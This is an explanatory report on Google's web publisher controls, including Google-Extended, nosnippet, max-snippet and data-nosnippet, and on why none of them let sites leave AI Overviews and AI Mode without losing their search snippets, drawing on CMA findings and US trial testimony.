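# Why Google's site controls did not allow opting out of AI Overviews before 2026

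## What publishers wanted and how Google uses their pages

On 28 January 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the United Kingdom's competition regulator, opened a consultation on how Google uses other people's web pages in its generative AI, software that writes an answer instead of pointing to one. Google Search already had two prominent features of this sort. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above the usual links on the ordinary results page. AI Mode answers queries at length and takes follow-up questions, like a chatbot. Both rely on material from publishers, the CMA's term for anyone who puts material on the web, including newspapers, shops, hobbyists and public bodies. The CMA's provisional view was that publishers had too little choice, because they could not keep a page out of the AI features and still keep its normal place and appearance in the search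 results.

Google answered the same day with a short blog post, *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, by Ron Eden, who works on product management at the company. Eden wrote that Google was "exploring updates" to its controls so that sites could "specifically opt out" of generative AI in Search. The word "specifically" matters because publishers could already opt out of AI Overviews, but only by giving up other things too.

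Eden named several existing Google controls. Some build on robots.txt, a text file at the root of a website that tells crawlers (programs that collect web pages) which parts of the site they may fetch. Others govern image previews and Featured Snippets, the extracts that Google sometimes shows above the ordinary links, and Eden pointed out that these controls also apply to AI Overviews. The newest was Google-Extended, a name that a site can list in robots.txt to refuse certain AI uses of its pages, mostly outside Search. Eden did not mention nosnippet or noindex by name. Publishers write these instructions into individual pages, and Google recommended them to site owners in its guide from that period, *AI features and your website*.

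Search Engine Journal's *Google May Let Sites Opt Out Of AI Search Features*, a trade report on the announcement, pointed out that the post gave no timeline, technical specification or firm commitment. Progress was then faster than the post's wording suggested. Google said in March that it was developing the new controls, and in June the CMA made a version of its proposal binding.

### What publishers were asking for

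Three organisations complained jointly to the CMA in mid-2025, before the consultation: the Independent Publishers Alliance, the campaign group Movement for an Open Web, and Foxglove, a non-profit that brings legal cases about technology. Search Engine Journal reported that they wanted publishers to be able to opt out of the AI summaries without leaving Google Search.

Publishers worried about losing visits. A reader who gets the answer from a summary has less reason to click on the page it came from, and a page without visitors earns nothing from advertising or subscriptions. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026) reports that Google ran an internal randomised experiment on searches that would trigger an AI Overview, and that clicks to publishers' sites fell when the Overview appeared. The CMA redacted the size of the fall.

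Publishers and campaigners did not all want the same remedy. Tobitt (2026) collected their reactions in *Google ‘exploring updates’ to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews*, an article for the trade paper Press Gazette. Owen Meredith of the News Media Association, which represents large British newspaper publishers, welcomed the CMA's plan but preferred that Google fully separate its crawlers, with one for Search and others for AI products. Rosa Curling of Foxglove thought an opt-out would be meaningful only if Google could not demote the sites that used it. Tim Cowen of Movement for an Open Web argued that opting out would not bring back the traffic that AI Overviews take, and that publishers would only lose the few visits they still get from links inside the overviews.

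Cowen has a point, because if one cookery site withdraws its recipes, Google can still write an Overview from other sites, and the reader may still not click through to any of them. But the case for an opt-out rests partly on leverage. One publisher told the CMA that a right to withdraw would push Google to credit its sources better and send them more readers, since it would then have to persuade publishers to stay in. The CMA left the question of payment for later. In *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), it said it would watch the effect of its first measures for 12 months before deciding whether to act on fair terms for content.

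This report concerns the narrower problem of a publisher that has weighed all this and decided to withdraw from the AI features, but wants to lose nothing else by doing so.

### One recipe on its way through Google

This was hard to do because of how Google processes a page. Suppose a small cookery site publishes a recipe for marmalade cake, with a photograph, a list of ingredients, a method, and a paragraph on why the oven should be cooler than for a plain sponge.

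Google divides ordinary Search into crawling, indexing and serving. During crawling, Googlebot, Google's main crawler, discovers the recipe and downloads its text and images if the site's robots.txt file allows it. During indexing, Google analyses the downloaded copy, works out what the page is relevant to and whether it is the main version or a duplicate, and stores the result in a very large database called the index. Serving happens when somebody searches for "marmalade cake". Google finds matching pages in the index and ranks them using factors such as the searcher's location and device. The recipe then appears as a listing, with a title that links to the site and, beneath it, a line or two of descriptive text called the snippet. The snippet matters commercially because people read it when deciding whether to click.

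For a long time the exchange was mostly that Google got a copy of the page and the site got readers. Generative AI added new uses for the same copy. Reid's *Generative AI in Search* (2024) announced the American launch of AI Overviews on 14 May 2024, and Reuters' *Google expands AI-generated summaries to six new countries* (2024) reports that they reached Britain on 15 August. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes the first release of AI Mode, an opt-in test that began with paying subscribers in March 2025. Google opened it to everyone in the United States that May and brought it to the United Kingdom in July.

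Googlebot needs to visit a page, such as a cake recipe, only once for Google to use it in several ways. The CMA found that Google uses what this crawler collects for ordinary listings, for the AI features in Search, for AI services outside Search, and for developing the models behind them all. The differences between these uses affect what an opt-out can achieve.

Google may use a publisher's page to train Gemini, the family of models behind its AI products. Training creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, over an enormous quantity of text until it becomes good at predicting how text continues. A single page, such as a recipe for marmalade cake, changes the parameters very slightly, and the model does not keep a separate copy of the recipe to consult. Training is also hard to undo. In discussions that led to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google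 said it could stop adding a publisher's content to certain models used in Search, but that removing what was already in them would not be feasible.

The recipe may also go into fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular job. AI Overviews and AI Mode each run on a customised version of Gemini. Google said that AI Mode's custom training rewards the model for statements that are likely to be accurate and are supported by its inputs. At this stage, a cake recipe might help a model learn to summarise a long method in three sentences. Google told the CMA that fine-tuning teaches a model how to process information and has little to do with which information it then displays. How much of publishers' material goes into fine-tuning the Search models is not public, and the CMA qualified its reference to such use with "to the extent that occurs".

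Grounding, by contrast, happens when somebody asks a question. Google's *Response to Financial Times letter of 18th October* (2024), sent to a House of Lords committee, defines it as connecting a generative model's output to sources of information. Google also calls it retrieval-augmented generation, and explains how it works in Search. If someone asks how long a marmalade cake takes to bake and whether it will work without eggs, the model may first split this into several related searches, perhaps one on baking times and another on egg substitutes (Google calls this "query fan-out"). Google's normal ranking systems then fetch suitable pages from the index, including our recipe. The AI system uses the text of these pages to write an answer, and adds links to pages that support it.

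A grounded answer depends on the page much more directly than a trained model does. If the site corrects its baking time from 50 minutes to 60, an AI Overview can give the new figure once Google has crawled the page again, without any retraining. Google told the CMA that the models behind these features are trained to stay close to the snippets and links that a search returns. It also said that without grounding on a given publisher's pages, the features could not produce accurate, current and cited answers from that publisher's content. Grounding inside Search is therefore the use that matters most to a publisher worried about losing visits, because it shows the substance of the current page to readers who might otherwise have opened it.

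Google also grounds answers outside Search, mainly in its chatbot, the Gemini app, and in Vertex AI, a platform on which other companies build software with Google's models. Google tells developers that the model receives a prompt, determines whether a search would improve its answer, writes and runs the queries, processes the results, and returns a reply with its sources. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Gary Illyes Interviewed On AI Search, Content & SEO* (2025) summarises an interview in which Illyes said that Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode all use the Search index for grounding, and that Gemini does not fetch live pages.

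Once the recipe enters the process, Google handles it in much the same way whether the question comes from the Gemini app or the Google search box. But Google gave publishers different controls for the two cases. Google-Extended covers grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI, but not in Search.

### The test for a working opt-out

The CMA described what publishers needed in terms that translate easily into a test. They should be able to withhold content from Google's generative AI without any effect on their position or display in general search that would reduce their traffic. Applied to AI Overviews and AI Mode, that gives three conditions. A working opt-out must:

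1. keep the page's content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode;
2. leave the page's ordinary listing, including its snippet, unchanged;
3. cause no loss of ranking in the ordinary results.

The opt-out works if Google neither uses the recipe page to write an AI Overview nor links to the page in one. An Overview may still mention marmalade cake, or even give the same baking time, because other sites publish similar recipes and Google may draw on those. This test also does not cover training. Many publishers object to training, with good reason, but it is a separate problem. A control could stop a model from learning from the recipe without stopping an Overview from paraphrasing it, or the reverse.

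The ranking condition is stricter than the rule that the CMA proposed in January. That draft would have forbidden Google to use ranking signals whose *purpose* was to push down publishers who had opted out, and the CMA accepted that Google might be unable to control every indirect effect on its ranking algorithm. But the cookery site loses readers if its recipe slips from third place to ninth, whatever the purpose of the signals. The ranking condition is also the hardest to check from outside, because rankings shift all the time for unrelated reasons and a site owner cannot see where a page would have ranked without the opt-out. Publishers therefore depend heavily on what Google says about its own systems and on whatever a regulator can get it to disclose.

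### Where a control acts

A publisher can try to block the recipe at several points along its path, and the point it chooses determines what else it blocks.

A publisher can first withhold a page at the crawling stage, by blocking Googlebot in robots.txt. Google then does not get the text at all, either for the AI features or for the snippet. This is drastic only because one crawler collects pages for so many purposes. The CMA noted that if Google ran separate crawlers, publishers could allow crawling for some uses and refuse it for others, which is what Meredith was asking for.

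A publisher can instead let Googlebot read a page but mark it noindex, so that Google leaves it out of its index. The ordinary results and the grounded answers both come from that index, so the page disappears from both.

The nosnippet instruction applies at a later stage, when Google displays the recipe. It keeps the recipe in the index and in the results but forbids Google to show an extract from it. Google also treats the instruction as a refusal to let AI Overviews and AI Mode use the text, and it requires a page to be eligible for a snippet before either feature can show it as a supporting link. A publisher therefore cannot use nosnippet to keep the recipe out of AI answers without also losing the description under its link.

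The last point is use. A control here lets Google crawl, index, rank and list the recipe as before, and takes effect only when a particular product would use the text for a particular purpose. Google-Extended works this way, so it hardly affects the search listing, but it covers only some products.

Robots.txt suits decisions about a whole site or a section of it, such as everything under a "recipes" directory, while an instruction inside the page works better for individual recipes. That instruction has no effect until Googlebot returns and reads it, which Google estimates can take from several days to several months.

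On this account, the missing control would govern how Google uses pages, as Google-Extended does, but inside Search, at the point where the ranking systems pass pages to the model that writes the answer. It would not affect a page's listing or snippet. Google told the CMA that developing a control over this kind of grounding was technically feasible.

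## Google-Extended and why it does not reach AI Overviews

The cheapest control for the cookery site to try is Google-Extended, because it leaves the search listing alone. The owner only has to add two lines to the site's robots.txt file. They appear in Search Engine Land's *Google introduces Google-Extended to let you block Bard, Vertex AI via robots.txt*, a report from launch day in September 2023:

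```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

The first line specifies the user agent the rule applies to, and the slash in the second stands for every path on the site. A longer set of rules can make exceptions. An example in Google's crawler documentation blocks a whole archive directory but allows one page in it. The cookery site could likewise let Gemini use its marmalade cake recipe and withhold the others, or do the reverse. It could not withhold a single paragraph of a page this way. The CMA pointed out that Google-Extended is less granular in this respect than the instructions publishers put in the pages themselves.

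Rules in robots.txt usually address crawlers, but Google-Extended is not one. OpenAI's GPTBot, for comparison, is a program that visits websites, and a site that disallows it can expect the visits to stop. Google-Extended sends no requests, so it never appears in server logs, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining Google-Extended*. Googlebot still fetches pages even when a site disallows Google-Extended, and Google then checks robots.txt to see what else it may do with the copies. Google describes this as using the name "in a control capacity".

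Rijo notes that Google generally keeps its copy of a robots.txt file for up to 24 hours, so a new Google-Extended rule should apply within about a day, whereas an instruction inside a page has to wait for Googlebot's next visit. However, the publisher cannot check whether the rule works. A site that blocks GPTBot can look for GPTBot in its logs, but a Google-Extended rule makes no difference to the logs, so the publisher has to rely on Google to honour it inside its own systems.

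### From Bard to Gemini

Google-Extended came out of a public consultation that Danielle Romain, Google's vice president for trust, opened in July 2023. In her post, *A principled approach to evolving choice and control for web content*, Romain (2023) acknowledged that the existing controls for publishers were older than the new AI uses of their pages. OpenAI moved faster than Google and published GPTBot in August. Search Engine Land reported at the end of September that 242 of the 1,000 most popular websites had blocked it.

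Google launched Google-Extended on 28 September 2023. In the announcement, *An update on web publisher controls*, Romain (2023) wrote that sites could use it to manage whether they "help improve" Bard, as Google then called its chatbot, and the generative services on Vertex AI, including future models behind both. "Help improve" suggests training, but it leaves open whether Bard could still look up a page from the site and answer from it.

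The announcement also left out Search, although Google was already testing AI summaries there under the name Search Generative Experience, the forerunner of AI Overviews. On 10 October, less than two weeks after Google-Extended launched, Search Engine Roundtable reported that the control did not work for that test.

Google later revised its description several times. In February 2024 it replaced "Bard" with "Gemini Apps" and added that Google-Extended did not affect a site's inclusion or ranking in Google Search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google-Extended Bot (Token) Does Not Affect Google Search* (2024) quotes Google as explaining that it made the addition because of feedback from publishers. Sites that get many of their readers from Google have reason to be nervous about any rule that restricts what Google can do.

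By late 2024 Google also stated in the description that Grounding with Google Search, the Vertex AI service that supplies search results to models in other companies' software, did not use pages that had disallowed Google-Extended. Google's *Changelog* dates the most thorough rewrite of the description to 25 April 2025, again after feedback from publishers. Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Gemini/Vertex AI User Agent Documentation* prints the old and new versions together. Google replaced "help improve" with two uses: training future generations of the Gemini models that power the Gemini app and Vertex AI, and grounding in those products.

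Publishers were slow to adopt Google-Extended, although Google stated no penalty in Search for using it. Rijo cites a Reuters Institute count from the end of 2023, when 24% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries opted out of Google's AI uses and 48% blocked OpenAI. In December 2025 BuzzStream, a software company, found that 46% of 100 leading British and American news sites blocked Google-Extended and 62% blocked GPTBot. Among the British sites, only 29% blocked Google-Extended. The two samples differ too much to show a trend, but in both, fewer sites blocked Google than OpenAI.

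Part of the reason may be that a site that uses Google-Extended gives up links it might have received outside Search, in the Gemini app's answers, because the same rule refuses both training and grounding. A publisher can't use it to keep its recipes out of the training data while still letting Gemini cite them. Haynes, a search consultant, thinks in *Should you use Google-Extended in robots.txt* that most sites would do better to allow both. She explains that her writing earns money indirectly, through the trust it builds, which is not true of a newspaper.

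Google plans to keep this bundling in a newer system. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google and other AI companies intend to recognise a shared robots.txt signal that would let a site refuse training by all of them at once. The signal is based on work at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, and Google aims to support it in 2027. If a site uses the signal and does not mention Google-Extended, Google intends to treat Google-Extended as disallowed. On that reading, a publisher that objects only to training would also be excluded from grounding in the Gemini app, unless it allowed Google-Extended by name.

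### Which uses the rule stops

In January 2026, when Google said it was exploring a Search opt-out, a site that had disallowed Google-Extended was in this position:

| What Google might do with the recipe | Did Google-Extended stop it? |
|---|---|
| Train the Gemini models behind the Gemini app and Vertex AI | Yes |
| Ground answers in the Gemini app | Yes |
| Ground answers through Google Search on Vertex AI | Yes |
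| Fine-tune models for use in Search | No |
| Ground AI Overviews and AI Mode | No |
| Show the ordinary listing and snippet | No |

The fine-tuning row is the least obvious, and Google's published description did not state it explicitly. The evidence comes from Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, who testified in federal court in Washington on 2 May 2025. Judge Amit Mehta had ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised search, and Collins was testifying at the three-week trial on remedies. Deccan Herald's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out* carries Bloomberg's full account of his testimony.

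Diana Aguilar, a lawyer for the Department of Justice, asked Collins whether Google's search organisation, once given a Gemini model, could train it on data that publishers had opted out of training. "Correct," Collins replied, adding "for use in search".

Aguilar asked how much more data this gave the search organisation than DeepMind had used for its own models. Collins did not know, so Aguilar produced an internal document from August 2024 titled "Search GenAI <> Gemini v3". It showed that Google had started with 160 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, and had removed 80 billion of them by filtering out material from publishers that had opted out. Mehta asked whether that meant half of the total, and Collins confirmed that it did.

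DeepMind apparently did remove the opted-out text from this dataset, and there was a lot of it. The document is weaker evidence of how much of that text the search organisation used. Collins confirmed that the search organisation was able to train on the excluded material, but Bloomberg does not report him saying that it had trained on all 80 billion tokens, or on any particular share. The 160 billion tokens were also probably only part of Gemini's training data, since large models of that period commonly learned from trillions.

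Bloomberg also softened its wording within a day. In the version published in Deccan Herald, the opt-out covers only DeepMind's work. In an updated version, Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Train Search AI With Web Content After AI Opt-Out* (2025), the opt-out covers DeepMind's work, and other parts of Google can "further train" the models for their own products. The first wording might suggest that another division could build a new model from scratch on all the content that publishers had opted out. The revised wording describes fine-tuning, the extra training of an existing model, and it fits the exchange with Aguilar better.

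Suppose the cookery site had disallowed Google-Extended before Google collected the data for a new Gemini model. DeepMind would leave the marmalade cake recipe out of that data and pass the finished model to Google's search organisation, which could still use the recipe to train the model to write search summaries. Google could also still base an AI Overview on the current version of the recipe.

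Google-Extended can affect AI Overviews indirectly, since it can keep a publisher's recipe out of the original training of a model that Google later adapts for Search. Google's help pages now direct publishers to it for limiting the training of the models behind the Search features. But Google-Extended does little for a publisher worried about losing visits, because it does not affect grounding in Search. Neither does the newer right to refuse fine-tuning, which the CMA added to its requirement in response to its consultation.

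### Why the boundary runs around Search

Google grounds answers in much the same way in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, so the technology does not explain why Google-Extended covers one and not the other. If a cooking site blocks Google-Extended and someone asks both about egg substitutes, the site's recipe is kept out of the Gemini app's answer but can still appear in AI Mode's.

Google-Extended does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode because both are parts of Google Search, and Google-Extended is for products outside Search. Google's guide for site owners describes AI as "integral to how Search functions" and therefore recommends using robots.txt rules for Googlebot to manage crawling for Search. It recommends Google-Extended for limiting training and grounding in "some of Google's other systems". A Google spokesperson gave Bloomberg a similar explanation, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Website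 Owners Have Decreasing Control Over Their Presentation in Google’s Results*, saying that Googlebot governs AI Overviews because AI and the search engine are deeply entwined. The spokesperson added that the results page presents information in various formats, including images and graphics.

On this view, an AI Overview is another way of displaying search results. Haynes compares these answers to "very long featured snippets". Google had shown featured snippets above the links for years before it had a model to write answers, and it had never treated them as a separate product with its own crawler rule.

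The CMA uses a similar classification. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status", a legal designation that lets the regulator impose rules on a company with entrenched market power. The designation included AI Overviews and AI Mode as part of Google's general search services, but left out the Gemini assistant and Vertex AI.

Google-Extended does not reach AI Overviews because it is a control for products outside Search, and AI Overviews are part of Search. This does not explain why Google offered no similar control within Search. The CMA's January proposal showed that it did not conclude from AI Overviews being part of Search that publishers must accept Search as a single package.

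Google-Extended's exclusion of Search mattered more over time. When Google set that limit in 2023, its chatbot was the obvious place to find an answer written by Google's AI, and the summaries in Search were an experiment. By the middle of 2025, AI Overviews and AI Mode were ordinary parts of Search. Google kept revising its description of Google-Extended throughout this period but still excluded Search, so a growing share of its AI answers appeared where publishers could not opt out.

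### How publishers misread the control

The most damaging mistake was to add the two lines and assume that AI Overviews would stop using the site. Some published advice encouraged this. AI Pay Per Crawl's *Google-Extended crawler profile*, an online guide, correctly explains that the rule restricts how Google uses a page and does not stop Google from crawling it. But it wrongly lists AI Overviews among the uses that the rule prevents, and attributes the list to Google's documentation. A publisher that followed this guide would have seen no error message, because the rule was valid and Google obeyed it, but the recipe could still have appeared in AI Overviews.

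Google had warned against this reading. Search Engine Journal quotes Google's guidance about AI Overviews, which describes Google-Extended as "not a method for managing how your content appears in Google Search". But a publisher had to find that sentence and already know that Google regards an AI Overview as content appearing in Search. Google's shorter descriptions were less helpful. The January 2026 blog post described Google-Extended as a way for sites to manage how their content is used "to train our Gemini models", without mentioning that the search organisation could train versions of those models further. Anyone who knew that AI Overviews ran on Gemini might reasonably have concluded that the control covered them.

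Many people, including some who follow search for a living, also mistook Google-Extended for a crawler. Search Engine Land called it "the new crawler" at launch. Search Engine Roundtable, which had reproduced Google's explanation in 2024, ran a headline in May 2025 about "Google's AI Crawler For Gemini, Google-Extended". The Bloomberg article that Pixel Envy quotes says Google uses a separate crawler for Gemini. Google's documentation may add to the confusion because it includes the name in a list of crawlers. The error matters because it suggests that blocking Google-Extended keeps a page from reaching Google's AI, when Googlebot has already collected the page and Google-Extended only affects which products may use it.

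Pixel Envy's post on the differences between Google's products understates what Google-Extended does by describing it as relevant only to training. The rule also covers grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI, and a news site may well gain more from refusing grounding than from refusing training.

Rijo reports that later research by BuzzStream found that 92.3% of top news sites that refused Google-Extended still appeared as citations in AI answers. This may reflect the control's narrow scope rather than a failure by Google to honour it, because BuzzStream combined citations from ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google-Extended has no effect on ChatGPT, which belongs to OpenAI, and it does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode. Only the Gemini citations could indicate whether Google was honouring the rule, and the combined figure does not isolate them.

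### What Google told Parliament and what the CMA found

In the autumn of 2024, the UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was holding an inquiry into the future of news. On 18 October the Financial Times wrote to the committee that Google-Extended applied only to training. The newspaper said Google could still use a publisher's articles for grounding, retrieving them to answer questions in real time, and could sell that service to other companies, unless the publisher left Google Search altogether.

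Katie O'Donovan, a director of public policy at Google, replied in a letter on 20 November that this was "not an accurate description of how our products work". She rebutted the claim about other companies by saying that Grounding with Google Search, Google's service for developers, does not use pages from sites that have disallowed Google-Extended, and that those sites can stay in Search. She made the same commitment for the Gemini app.

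The Financial Times was wrong on that point, though its mistake was understandable. O'Donovan referred the committee to Google's developer documentation, but the description of Google-Extended there mentioned grounding only for Vertex AI at the time. For the Gemini app, it still used the old "help improve" wording. Google added grounding in the Gemini app to the description when it rewrote it in April 2025, five months after the letter.

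The letter is a much weaker reply on AI Overviews. They also rely on grounding, the practice the Financial Times objected to, but O'Donovan mentioned them only near the end, among the features covered by Google's limits on extracts. So the newspaper had overstated its case in saying that publishers would have to leave Search entirely, since they could give up their snippets instead. But O'Donovan did not claim that Google-Extended kept anything out of AI Overviews, and she named no other control that would do so while leaving the ordinary listing unchanged. British lawmakers later asked another Google representative, named Carter, whether publishers could opt out of AI Overviews and still benefit from Search. Digiday, a trade publication on media and marketing, reported that Carter gave no clear answer.

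The CMA's January 2026 consultation found "a lack of clarity" over the scope of Google-Extended, which left publishers uncertain how it worked in practice. The CMA cited five responses to its requests for information, without naming the respondents. It also cited internal Google documents about updating the description of the control, but redacted what they showed.

This finding concerned Google's AI products outside Search, not whether Google-Extended covered AI Overviews. Google had named the Gemini app and Vertex AI, but the CMA thought it unclear how, or whether, the control applied to other AI-generated content outside Search. The finding does not contradict O'Donovan's letter to the Lords, which defended the control for the products Google had named. A publisher could believe everything in the letter and still not know whether the control would cover Google's next AI service.

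Google tried to make this clearer on 24 November 2026 by giving Google-Extended its own documentation page. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles, Feedback & AI Training Control Documents* that the new description takes a "product-agnostic approach" so that it can stay the same as the technology changes. The article also reports that Google published an explanation of how its controls affect training and grounding. Google told site owners that it had not changed how it honours the rule.

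### Google-Extended against the test

Google-Extended meets the condition about the ordinary listing, one of the three for a working opt-out, because the recipe's title and snippet appear in the results as before.

Google-Extended very probably meets the ranking condition too, although the evidence is mostly Google's word. From February 2024 Google said that the control did not affect a site's ranking, and since April 2025 it has said that it does not use the control as a ranking signal. The newer wording is a weaker assurance, because it leaves room for an indirect effect on ranking. It is hard to see how one would arise here, when Google has the same page in the same index with the same snippet. The CMA, which could demand internal documents, reported Google's assurance without disputing it, and its criticism of Google-Extended was about clarity.

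One finding seems to contradict this. Rijo reports that Hangcheng Zhao of Rutgers and Ron Berman of Wharton found that news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly visits within six weeks of blocking AI companies' crawlers, among which the researchers included Google-Extended. But they measured visits, not positions in Google's results, and counted several companies' crawlers together. Separating out the effect of Google-Extended would be difficult because publishers rarely use it alone. In the Reuters Institute count, 97% of the news sites that blocked Google also blocked OpenAI.

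Google-Extended does not meet the remaining condition, which was the publisher's reason for wanting an opt-out. Even when the rule works as Google describes, Google can still take the ingredients, the method and the advice about the cooler oven from its index and use them to write an AI Overview. A publisher that wants to stop this has to use Google's Search controls, beginning with the ones that limit how much of a page's text Google may show.

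## Nosnippet, max-snippet and data-nosnippet

Google's guide for site owners recommended four controls for limiting what Search shows from a page: nosnippet, max-snippet, data-nosnippet and noindex. Noindex removes the page from Search. The other three keep it in the results but limit how much of its text Google may use. Unlike Google-Extended, they apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode, but they also change the ordinary snippet. Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications* gives the rules for all three.

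### Nosnippet

Nosnippet applies to a whole page. The usual way to set it is with a robots meta tag, a line in the part of the page's code that browsers do not display:

```
<meta name="googlebot" content="nosnippet">
```

The name "googlebot" limits the instruction to Google. If the cookery site uses "robots" instead, the instruction applies to every search engine, and the marmalade cake recipe may lose its description in Bing as well.

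A PDF has nowhere to put a meta tag. For a printable version of the recipe, the site's server can send the same instruction in an HTTP header, part of the information that travels with a file when a server delivers it:

```
X-Robots-Tag: googlebot: nosnippet
```

The header works for ordinary pages too. A single server rule can add it to every page on the site, so a publisher that wants nosnippet everywhere doesn't have to edit each page.

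Once Google has read a page's nosnippet instruction, it shows no text snippet or video preview for that page in any form of search result. Google lists these forms as web search, Google Images, AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover, its feed of suggested articles. The title and link stay, and a still image may also stay if Google thinks it helps searchers.

As of August 2026, Google described nosnippet as also stopping AI Overviews and AI Mode from using a page's text as a "direct input". That phrase was already in Google's robots meta tag documentation in March 2025, when Google added AI Mode to it, according to PPC Land's *Google adds AI Mode to robots meta tag documentation* (2025). Publishers could therefore rely on that wording well before January 2026, when Google announced that it was exploring a new opt-out.

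Google gave the CMA a plainer assurance in reply to a formal request for information. The CMA quotes Google as saying that Search "will not use content on webpages marked with nosnippet for creating AI Overviews", and will not display that content alongside them. This is better than a promise only about display, which would still let an Overview paraphrase a page without quoting it. The quoted reply covers only AI Overviews, so publishers have to rely on the published documentation for AI Mode.

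A site could use nosnippet to opt out of AI Overviews while staying in Google's index, but it lost the description under its link. Pixel Envy's claim that a site could opt out only by leaving the index was therefore wrong.

### Max-snippet

Max-snippet also applies to a whole page, by meta tag or by header, but it takes a number of characters:

```
<meta name="googlebot" content="max-snippet:50">
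```

This line limits the recipe's snippet to 50 characters. A value of 0 has the same effect as nosnippet, and a value of -1 lets Google choose the length. Google ignores the instruction if it cannot read the value as a number.

The same limit applies to how much of the page AI Overviews and AI Mode may use as direct input. It limits the amount of text but not which text Google uses, so the 50 characters may come from the recipe's introduction or from the line that gives the oven temperature.

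Google applies the max-snippet limit to each search result and notes that the same page can appear as more than one result. When an AI feature splits one question into several searches, it is unclear from Google's specification whether the answer could draw on 50 characters from a page once or several times.

### Data-nosnippet

Data-nosnippet works on a passage inside a page. The publisher adds it to the code that surrounds the text:

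```
<p>This sentence can appear in a snippet
<span data-nosnippet>but this part cannot</span>.</p>
```

Google accepts the `data-nosnippet` attribute only on span, div and section elements, so a publisher that wants to hide a paragraph has to wrap it in one of these. The attribute also has no "off" setting. Writing `data-nosnippet="false"` still hides the text, because Google looks only for the attribute's name.

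For ordinary listings, Google picks its snippet from the text not marked data-nosnippet. The effect on AI features is less certain. Google's promise about "direct input" appears in the entries for nosnippet and max-snippet, but not in the section on data-nosnippet, which covers only snippets. Google's guide to AI features recommends data-nosnippet alongside the others, but for limiting the information "shown" from a page.

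Google probably keeps text marked with data-nosnippet away from the model. In the Bloomberg report that Pixel Envy quotes, Google said that publishers could block "parts of pages" from appearing in AI Overviews, and data-nosnippet is the control for parts of pages. But Google's written commitment about use as well as display applies to nosnippet, not to data-nosnippet.

### One article, three kinds of markup

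Suppose the cookery site publishes its recipe as an article with a one-sentence summary, followed by the body:

```
<p>Marmalade cake bakes best in a cool oven, for about 60 minutes.</p>
<div>
  <p>Heat the oven to 160°C. The sugar in the marmalade browns
  quickly, so a hotter oven burns the crust before the middle sets.
  Beat the butter and sugar, then add the eggs one at a time.</p>
</div>
```

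The site applies nosnippet or max-snippet by adding the matching meta tag, without changing the article. It can keep only the body out of snippets by changing the body's `<div>` to `<div data-nosnippet>`. Someone then searches for how long to bake a marmalade cake.

| Markup | Text under the ordinary link | Text that AI Overviews and AI Mode may use directly |
|---|---|---|
| None | A passage of Google's choosing, perhaps the summary | Summary and body |
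| `nosnippet` | None | None |
| `max-snippet:50` | Up to 50 characters, such as "Marmalade cake bakes best in a cool oven" | Up to 50 characters |
| `data-nosnippet` on the body | The summary, or part of it | The summary, and probably not the body |

A recipe page that uses nosnippet appears in search results with only its title, the site's address and perhaps its photograph, while competing recipes keep their descriptions. The CMA cites Google research in which a similar loss of detail cut traffic to publishers by 45%.

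The cookery site would lose somewhat less than a newspaper. Recipe sites often include structured data, standard labels in a page's code for facts such as ingredients, cooking time and readers' ratings. Google can still use these labels to show the recipe in a carousel, a row of illustrated results, even when the publisher has restricted the text preview. But the carousel does not restore the ordinary link's description.

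### Whether a partial control avoids the trade-off

Hiding the body but not the summary keeps a useful description in the listing and keeps the method, which took the most work, out of the AI answer. But an AI Overview could still use the summary to tell this searcher that the cake needs about an hour in a cool oven, which is all they wanted to know.

News publishers would find this even harder, because the opening paragraph of a news story usually gives the main facts, and the text that best persuades people to click often also best answers their question.

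Max-snippet has a similar weakness. "60 minutes" is ten characters, so it easily fits within a limit of 50. The site could lower the limit until little of value fits, but the same limit applies to the ordinary snippet, so no setting keeps text out of the AI features without also shortening the search listing.

A more promising approach is to put the whole article inside data-nosnippet and leave one sentence outside it as a teaser, such as "Why this cake needs a cooler oven than a sponge, and how long to leave it in". The site could also put that sentence in a description tag, a separate line of code that Google sometimes uses for the snippet. The listing would then give searchers a reason to click, and the AI features would get very little text.

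This is the closest option, but it still changes the listing. Google (2019) explained in *More options to help websites preview their content on Google Search* that it tries to choose a preview that shows why a page is relevant to the particular search. Someone looking for a marmalade cake without eggs might have seen the recipe's line on egg substitutes, but with everything except the teaser hidden, that person sees the same text as everyone else. The page also remains eligible for a snippet, so an AI Overview could still link to it, even though the publisher wanted to be out of the feature altogether.

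### What "direct input" leaves out

"Direct input" fits grounding. The phrase doesn't naturally extend to training, and Google does not list training among the effects of nosnippet.

*Google's Stance on Publisher Controls in the AI Age*, published by SISTRIX, which sells search analysis software, takes internal Google documents to suggest that nosnippet might also keep a page out of training, and that Google did not want to admit this in public. One of those documents is *Search (incl SGE) Publisher Controls* (2024), a Google slide deck that became an exhibit in the US search monopoly case. The slide on nosnippet refers to "grounding & display", which is weak support for a claim about training.

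However, other evidence suggests that nosnippet did not control fine-tuning. The CMA probably would not have required Google to offer a separate control over fine-tuning in June 2026 if nosnippet already provided one. Google also distinguishes AI input from training in *Search generative AI control*, its help page for the opt-out it released later that year. Opting out stops a site's content from serving as an input to AI responses, but the setting "doesn't affect AI training".

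So a publisher that put nosnippet on its recipe could not be sure that Google would leave the recipe out of training, and still needed Google-Extended to opt it out of training for the base Gemini models.

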